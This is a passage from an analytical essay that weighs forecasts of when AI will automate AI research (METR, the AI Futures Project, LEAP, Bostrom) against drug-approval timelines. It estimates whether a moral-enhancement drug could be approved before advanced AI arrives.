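| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

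The methods are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent burst of progress was partly luck, several of the dates will be too early.

A simpler forecast from August shows how this kind of extrapolation works. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wanted to know when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. They assumed that the extra speed AI gives to programmers doubles at a steady rate. If AI now makes programmers *u* times as fast, an Automated Coder would make them *U* times as fast, and the extra speed doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

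**d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).**

Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present speed of 2, a required speed of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, the Automated Coder would arrive after 21 months, in May 2028. An earlier METR experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by only a year, to May 2029.

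OpenAI's target is close to these dates. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal, not a forecast, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound confident.

#### METR's time horizons

METR also measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the time horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) by September 2027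 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028.

The time horizons are uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people would take on each task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At the present rate, the horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so errors of this kind hardly affect the forecast. Whether success on these tasks carries over to the rest of AI research matters much more.

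### Why 2027 may be too early

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and AI companies can train their models more easily on such tasks than on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the same update. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that did research but chose poor experiments would need human supervisors, however fast it wrote the code.

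AI agents also perform less well inside the companies than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed about 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with extrapolations from METR's measurements. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

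A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real research improved as fast as its benchmark results, it would be 18 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is growing because performance on real research is improving more slowly, in which case the delay could be much longer. Progress on real work is still fast, however, since OpenAI's own figure doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

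In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and the extra experiments also speed up progress. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any further help from AI.

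Tadepalli also doubts employees' accounts of how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees reported gains of up to a factor of 12. Even a factor of 7 would imply that the company would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed.

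Tadepalli's other main objection is that AI that can automate AI research might still be unable to do some other kinds of work. Learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty may require data that nobody can collect quickly, and METR's study of Anthropic did not address this. If Tadepalli is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher might open the risk window in 2027 without closing it soon afterwards, which would leave more time for a moral enhancer. However, an AI would not need to excel at every profession to be dangerous, since skill at AI research and hacking might be enough.

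Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The trend towards automated research is strong, but estimates of the exact year rely heavily on one partly redacted study of one company.

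### The expert panel's later dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which made the medical forecasts described earlier, gave its forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
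- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Without that assumption, the chances are roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

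| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2050 if it happens |
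| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median of 2047 if it happens |

#### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The forecasts differ partly because their milestones differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good at one job, whereas LEAP's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. Wording can also change forecasts dramatically. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116.

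LEAP's test also adds a delay, because AGI would not count as having arrived until more than half the panel agreed that it existed. Experts might argue for years about whether a system met the definition. A company might also keep such a system for its own use, in which case it would not be commercially available. The risk window could therefore open, and perhaps close, before LEAP's milestone arrived.

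The panel also answered six months before METR published its study of Anthropic, and it is hard to know how much the experts would change their forecasts now. The share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, had already risen from 38 per cent in mid-2025 to 53 per cent in spring 2026.

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will speed up AI research. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at the old pace. It would take five years at twice that pace, and about 2.2 years if the pace started at twice the old one and then doubled every year. Forecasters can therefore agree on how good AI is today and how much work is left, but still give dates years apart for the same milestone. Those who expect computing power, data or slow experiments to hold research back will give later dates.

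### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that anything these leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months.

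The forecasts were wrong by wide margins. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

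The LEAP survey that produced the 2050 median also included a short-term forecast that was nearly met before the survey closed. Experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

This record is a good reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, but it does not show by how many years. Most of the questions that forecasters got wrong were about benchmarks, where AI has improved fastest. They were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

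#### The AI Futures Project's changes of mind

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of that year they had moved their estimates later, and Kokotajlo did not expect even an Automated Coder until late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than expected.

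| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026, for an Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, for an Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026, for a Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most surprising. In about three months, Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027. The forecast moved this far because of one report, so it could move back if the next one is disappointing.

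The August ranges show how unsure the forecasters were. Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland, a prominent forecaster of fast AI progress, gave an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 40 years.

*AI 2027* has held up well for such a specific prediction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the group had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. On one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, METR's findings would put events five months ahead of the scenario.

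### Proposals that would give people more time

All the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A slowdown could delay the window's opening or keep it open longer once AI is dangerous. Either would postpone the deadline for a sponsor that starts developing an enhancer now. But a sponsor that waits for powerful AI to design the drug would benefit only from extra time after that AI arrives.

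#### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. The most relevant is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

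These delays are much shorter than the time it takes to develop a drug. If four generations of models separated today's AI from superintelligence, a 90-day wait at each step would add at most a year, and ten generations would add at most two and a half years. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The waiting period is meant to give people time to test a new model before it speeds up research, and it might do that well without adding enough time for a moral enhancer to be approved.

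#### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public statement by employees of leading AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported its release on 28 July 2026. When it had 1,171 signatories, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere at once.

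The statement calls for the ability to slow down AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. Governments would still have to build the tools, agree to use them and check that others were complying. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, governments have about a year to do this first.

#### A pause and an international agreement

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to go much further. They say that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Ideally, they would like the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement. They refer readers to the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published earlier in 2026, for the agreement. Postponing superintelligence until 2040 would leave an enhancer's sponsor about 13 years, enough for a drug developed at Compass's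 pace with psilocybin.

Governments may not want to wait that long, even if they can agree. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today. He assumes that safety work gradually reduces the risk of launching superintelligence, while people continue to die of illnesses it could cure. In most versions of his model that favour waiting, the best delay is less than ten years.

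For example, suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live, as Bostrom assumes, so about 2.5 per cent die of ordinary causes each year. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, which is much more than the 2.5 per cent who die in that year. After seven years the risk is down to about 10 per cent, and another year would reduce it by only about 2 points. That is slightly less than the share of people who would die while waiting, so it would be better to launch the AI.

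Bostrom leaves out the interests of future generations. Persson and Savulescu want humanity to survive for many centuries, which could make a much longer delay worthwhile. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For many versions of his model, he recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. By then AI could already help to design drugs, but the pause would be too short for human trials.

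A long pause would make an enhancer more likely to arrive in time, but it would also weaken the case for moral enhancement. Governments and companies would have to agree to the pause before any enhancer was ready. If they kept to it for 13 years, they would have managed much of the cooperation that enhancement was supposed to make possible, and Persson and Savulescu would have been too pessimistic about what unenhanced people can do.

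## The two timetables compared

Under the quickest plausible plan, a sponsor that began in January 2027 would win approval for a moral enhancer in 2030. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, about three years before that approval and about nine years before approval of an ordinary new drug. If the LEAP experts are right, there would usually be enough time to get a drug approved first, and the bigger obstacle would be that most drugs fail.

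### The chance of an approval in time

A drug has to succeed, and it has to do so before the deadline. The chance of both is

**L × [A(2030) × D(2030) + A(2031) × D(2031) + …],**

with one product for each year in which approval might come.

- *L* is the likelihood of approval. For a new moral enhancer, 7 per cent is a rough estimate.
- *A(y)* is the share of successful drugs that win approval in year *y*. These shares add up to 1, because they leave out the drugs that fail.
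- *D(y)* is the chance that the deadline comes after year *y*.

The sum over years matters because some successful drugs take much longer than others. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2035, and a quarter of successful drugs win approval in 2033, half in 2036 and a quarter in 2039. The fastest quarter would meet the deadline even though the middle date, 2036, falls after it. If the drug has a 0.07 chance of ever being approved, its chance of approval by the deadline is 0.07 × 0.25, or slightly under 2 per cent.

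Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, published a similar calculation under the name tsvibt (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*. He wanted to know how much it would help to start a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe at time *s*₁ instead of a later time *s*₂. His answer is

**∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt,**

where *f(t)* is the probability density for the plan taking *t* years and *F(u)* is the chance that the catastrophe has happened by time *u*. An earlier start helps only if the catastrophe would have fallen between the two finishing dates. With *L* set to 1, this is the difference between two values of the formula for moral enhancers, one for each starting date.

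Benson-Tilsen assumes that the plan's progress and the arrival of AI are independent, but says this may not be realistic. The formula for moral enhancers needs the same assumption, which is only roughly true because faster AI progress would bring the deadline forward and might also speed up the drug's development.

### Four plans that start in January 2027

The table uses the arrival of AI as the deadline for approving the enhancer, which is the hardest deadline to meet. The 2028 column roughly matches OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. The last two columns use LEAP's forecast of AGI.

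| Plan | Approval | AI arrives in 2027 (AI Futures Project) | AI arrives in 2028 | Chance that AGI has not arrived by approval (LEAP) | Chance of approval in time (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug, one large trial | 2030 | 3 years late | 2 years late | 94% | 13% |
| New molecule, 50-month minimum | Early 2031 | 4 years late | 3 years late | 92% | 6% |
| New drug ready for Phase 1 | 2036 | 9 years late | 8 years late | 85% | 6% |
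| Laboratory finding | 2039 to 2042 | 12 to 15 years late | 11 to 14 years late | 75–80% | 5–6% |

LEAP's published figures give a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The table assumes that the chance rises at a steady rate from zero in 2026 to the 2039 figure, then at another steady rate to the 2050 figure. The final column uses a 14 per cent likelihood of approval for an existing drug and 7 per cent for the others.

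The 2030 date assumes that AI halves the time needed to set up the trial, recruit participants and analyse the results. At today's speed, the same plan would end in May 2032. The plan also leaves out the Phase 2 trial that every candidate still needs. Adding it would move the 2030 date to 2033.

The 50-month minimum would be exceptionally fast, because it allows only 44 months, or 3.7 years, from the start of Phase 1 to approval. According to Smith and colleagues, the fastest tenth of recent drugs took up to about 4.3 years for infectious diseases, 4.9 for cancer and 6.2 for immune disorders. The lung cancer drug sotorasib took only 2.8 years, but its maker could choose patients with a particular mutation and win approval by showing that their tumours shrank. Developers of a moral enhancer would have no comparable early sign that a person's character was improving.

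For a new drug ready for Phase 1, the table uses Brown and colleagues' estimate that a typical innovative drug takes 9.1 years. This estimate adjusts for the FDA's special programmes and for repeated reviews, and is somewhat longer than the unadjusted median. Breakthrough designation was associated with a saving of 1.3 years, which would bring approval forward to late 2034. Needing more than one round of review was associated with an extra 1.8 years, which would delay approval until late 2037. The FDA has also been slower to approve drugs for the brain, taking an average of 16.5 months between 2012 and 2017, compared with 10.5 months for other drugs (Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, 2018).

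The dates in the last row are based on OpenAI's figure of 12 to 15 years from research to approval and may be too early for a drug that acts on the brain. Scientific American's *A Dearth of New Meds* gives an older estimate of about 18 years from laboratory to patient, which would mean 2045.

### If AI arrives in 2027

For the new drug that is ready for Phase 1 to be approved in time, the deadline must come after 2036. If AI is certain to arrive in 2027, the chance of that is zero, so the chance of an approval in time is 0.07 × 0 = 0. The result is also zero for the other three plans, and it would be zero even if a drug had a 100 per cent likelihood of approval.

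Nor could AI speed up the work enough. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) divides a project into work that AI can accelerate and biological processes that take a fixed time:

**total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + fixed time.**

Its example is a three-year research project in which only three months cannot be shortened. If AI made the thinking 100 times faster and the laboratory work outside those three months 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months.

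A drug trial has much more fixed time. In the 50-month schedule, participants spend 18 months on treatment across Phases 2 and 3. If AI made everything else ten times faster, including the FDA's review, the schedule would still take about 21 months and end in October 2028. Even if everything else took no time, it would end in July 2028, too late for a 2027 deadline.

Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, warns against confusing a trial's chance of success (*L* in the formula) with its speed (*A(y)*). Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers can predict from rats which drugs will work, so about 84 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of about 58 per cent. But fractures are uncommon, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. Serious wrongdoing by officials is also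 uncommon, so even an effective moral enhancer could take just as long to prove.

Researchers could shorten osteoporosis trials by measuring bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo reports that the effort to qualify this measure took 12 years, largely because companies held the trial data separately and had little reason to pay for something that would also help their competitors. A measure of moral conduct would face the same problems, and people would disagree far more about what it should measure.

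### If the expert panel is right

A laboratory finding might lead to approval in 2039. LEAP's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance that it will come by 2039. The chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent, which leaves an 80 per cent chance that the enhancer would be in time. Multiplying this by the 7 per cent chance of approval gives a 5.6 per cent chance of approval in time.

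Unlimited time would raise this chance only to 7 per cent, whereas a drug certain to win approval would raise it to 80 per cent. A sponsor who accepts the LEAP forecasts should therefore focus less on speed and more on testing additional candidates. Ten independent candidates would give about a 41 per cent chance of at least one approval in time. If all ten relied on the same mechanism, and that mechanism had a 20 per cent chance of working, the figure could not exceed 16 per cent.

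LEAP's dates are probably too late. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. A model had already reached 3.1 hours at that success rate in May 2026. If the task length doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later found for tasks that AI completes half the time, it would pass eight hours within about five months. The panel's definition of AGI covers more than software, so its AGI date may be off by less.

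The 7 per cent likelihood of approval is also generous. A sponsor would probably seek approval for a disorder such as intermittent explosive disorder, and the FDA would judge whether patients had fewer outbursts. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes approval as "a public judgment of safety and efficacy", but that judgement covers only the use on the label. Approval would not show that the drug made anyone more altruistic or fair. No drug has yet improved the morals of healthy people. If, for illustration, one in four drugs approved this way did so, the 5.6 per cent would fall to 1.4 per cent.

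### How long a pause would have to last

Each plan would need a pause in AI development as long as the number of years it is late. For a new drug approved in 2036, governments would have to hold back AI for nine years if it would otherwise arrive in 2027, or eight if it would arrive in 2028. An existing drug that won approval in 2030 would need a pause of only two or three years.

These are minimum lengths. A pause that ended in 2036 would allow enough time for only about half of the drugs that eventually succeed. To allow enough time for three-quarters of them, it would have to last until about 2038, judging by neurology and psychiatry drugs that used no expedited programme. If the drug then took a year to spread, the pause would have to last 11 or 12 years.

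A pause of eight or nine years is near the upper end of what Bostrom's model supports in most cases. In the model, a delay of ten years or more is usually best only if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress often does too because waiting barely reduces the risk.

Faster drug development could replace part of the pause. In *FAQ*, an essay on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen argues that if humanity has only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending a pause by a year. By this reasoning, a sponsor who saved a year by recruiting participants twice as fast would do as much good as diplomats who extended the pause by a year, probably at much lower cost. But a moral enhancer is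 neither the only possible solution nor a likely one, and another year of pause would give AI safety researchers more time even if the drug failed.

### If the danger lasts for years after AI arrives

The deadline is the end of the risk window, so an enhancer that arrives after advanced AI could still help. Suppose AI arrives in 2027, the window stays open until 2037 with the same risk each year, and a newly approved drug takes a year to spread. The existing drug would come into use in 2031, with about 60 per cent of the risk remaining, and the drug on the 50-month schedule in 2032, with half remaining. The ordinary new drug would come into use in 2037, as the window closed.

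A ten-year window would therefore be long enough for the two fastest plans but not the others, and some forecasters expect a much shorter one. Lifland and colleagues mention a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. If the window closes when superintelligence arrives, the sponsor of the fastest plan would still be recruiting participants for the trial.

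One commenter on *FAQ* gave a reason to expect a longer window. AI might soon be able to build its own successors but still have to train a new model each time it needed to learn a difficult skill. Training takes far longer than thinking through a problem, so AI could improve slowly for many years before it found a faster method. Another commenter objected that an AI with all the advantages of running on computers would improve much faster.

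The length of the window probably also depends on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts slower progress after a late arrival. If AI is difficult and expensive to improve, it will arrive later and also progress more slowly afterwards. An early arrival is more likely to come from improvements in software, which can build on one another faster than improvements in chip factories. A long window is therefore least likely if AI arrives in 2027, when the sponsor would need it most.

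### Treating only the people who make the decisions

A moral enhancer may need to reach only a few hundred people, such as the leaders of AI companies, their senior researchers and the officials who oversee them. Distribution would then be much faster. If a course of psilocybin takes three days of a therapist's time, 30 therapists could treat 500 people in 50 working days. Tablets could reach the same people within a week.

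But treating fewer people would not bring forward any of the approval dates in the table. A trial on only the 500 decision-makers would be too small to show whether the drug works. If half of them took a placebo, and 2 per cent of untreated people would do something seriously wrong during the trial, the placebo group would include about five such cases. Detecting a reduction of about 36 per cent, the size the ReINVEST team hoped for, would take about 4,800 people in each group. The sponsor would have to run the trial on other people and hope that the heads of AI companies responded in the same way.

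The group of 500 decision-makers could accept less evidence on safety. A study of 1,500 people can miss a serious side effect that affects 1 in 500. Such a side effect would be unacceptable in a drug for millions of healthy people, but it would probably harm only one of the decision-makers. They might reasonably accept this risk to avoid waiting for a 30,000-person safety study.

Benson-Tilsen's doubts about raising adults' intelligence also apply to moral enhancers. He points out that researchers who try a new method on a volunteer may have to wait a year for a single result. Animals are a poor substitute because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people. Researchers would therefore need a long series of experiments, each building on the last, which he expects to take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Moral motives are at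 least as hard to measure as intelligence, although a moral enhancer might need a smaller change in the brain.

The plan also assumes that someone can identify the right people years in advance, and that they will agree to treatment and stay in their jobs. Even then, better motives might not change their decisions. A chief executive who became more altruistic might still race ahead, believing that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win. To prevent this, the treatment would have to reach the leaders of all the companies and governments in the race, including those in China.

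### Why slow projects can still be worth starting

Benson-Tilsen makes the fullest case for working on enhancement that will probably arrive too late. He wants to use reproductive genetics to produce much more intelligent children, who might later work out how to make AI safe. He concedes that this would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrived within 15 years, since the children would still be growing up. But he thinks nobody should be more than about 80 per cent confident that AGI will arrive that soon.

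Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons. The first is that today's AI owes most of its abilities to examples produced by people, so its rapid improvement may be little evidence of an ability to develop new ideas by itself. The second is that he expects AI's help with programming to contribute little to the most important research, which depends on ideas. METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence against the second reason, though Anthropic's research may not include the kind of discovery he has in mind.

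His main argument is that even a small chance of a late arrival can justify a slow project. If AGI had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, given that it had not already arrived, it would probably come within 14 years. Having a solution ready in 40 years instead of 50 would still reduce the total risk by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent yearly chance, the reduction would be about 1 point.

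His 2022 model assumes that people with enhanced intelligence need 20 years before they can solve the problem, followed by ten stages of research averaging two years each. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, starting the plan in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 1.8 percentage points.

The same method works for a moral enhancer. The table shows the benefit of starting one year sooner, assuming that the drug has a 7 per cent chance of approval and that approval would take nine years.

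| Chance that AI arrives in any given year | Chance that it has not arrived after nine years | Extra chance of an approval in time from starting a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 0.22 percentage points |
| 10% | 39% | 0.27 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.007 percentage points |

The gain of a fifth of a percentage point depends on Benson-Tilsen's assumption that his plan would prevent the catastrophe if it finished in time. A moral enhancer would at best make a catastrophe less likely. If it removed a tenth of the risk, and catastrophe were otherwise certain, starting a year sooner would have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of preventing the catastrophe, at a 5 per cent yearly chance. The case for a moral enhancer is therefore much weaker than the case for a plan that would solve the whole problem.

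Still, even for someone who mostly believes the early forecasts, lack of time is not the only obstacle. Suppose a person gives the AI Futures Project's dates a 90 per cent chance of being right and LEAP's a 10 per cent chance. The chance that AI has not arrived by 2036 is then 0.10 × 0.85, or 8.5 per cent. That is slightly higher than the drug's 7 per cent chance of approval, so the two obstacles are about equally serious. The chance that the drug is approved before AI arrives is about 0.6 per cent, or about 3 per cent if the person considers the two forecasts equally likely.

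In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive calls for a balanced mix of projects. He agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has special advantages, such as addressing the case society would be least prepared for, but he rejected the advice to support only projects that produce results soon. His argument is a good reason to spend something on slow projects, but whether a moral enhancer should be among them depends on how it compares with the others.

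Forethought also argues that slow strategies are most valuable if AI arrives late. But it expects a lower risk of AI takeover in that case, because governments and researchers would have had longer to prepare. A late arrival would therefore make a moral enhancer most likely to be ready in time, but would leave less danger from AI for it to reduce. It would also mean more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. Human motives contribute directly to both, so the case for a slow moral enhancer depends largely on these two risks, which were the kind that originally worried Persson and Savulescu.

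### Using a drug without approval

Only an existing drug could meet a 2027 deadline. A doctor could prescribe propranolol or an SSRI to a willing AI executive in January 2027, with no new trial and no decision by the FDA. Success would then depend on how likely the drug is to improve the executive's decisions, rather than on when or whether it would be approved.

Nobody knows how likely today's candidate moral enhancers are to work. Only about 14 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 2 are later approved, and most drugs at that stage have better early evidence than any moral enhancer does. An executive who took one of today's candidates would therefore probably get no moral benefit, and might become less generous, as some people did on oxytocin.

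A large trial could begin alongside this early use, so that people could stop taking the drug if it proved useless or harmful. With a 2027 deadline, though, the results would come too late to guide anyone.

The lack of proof would also make the drug less useful even if it worked. A moral enhancer could slow a race between AI companies only if each company's leaders believed that the others had become more trustworthy. Good trials might persuade them. Without them, an executive who learned that a rival had started taking propranolol would have no reason to slow down.
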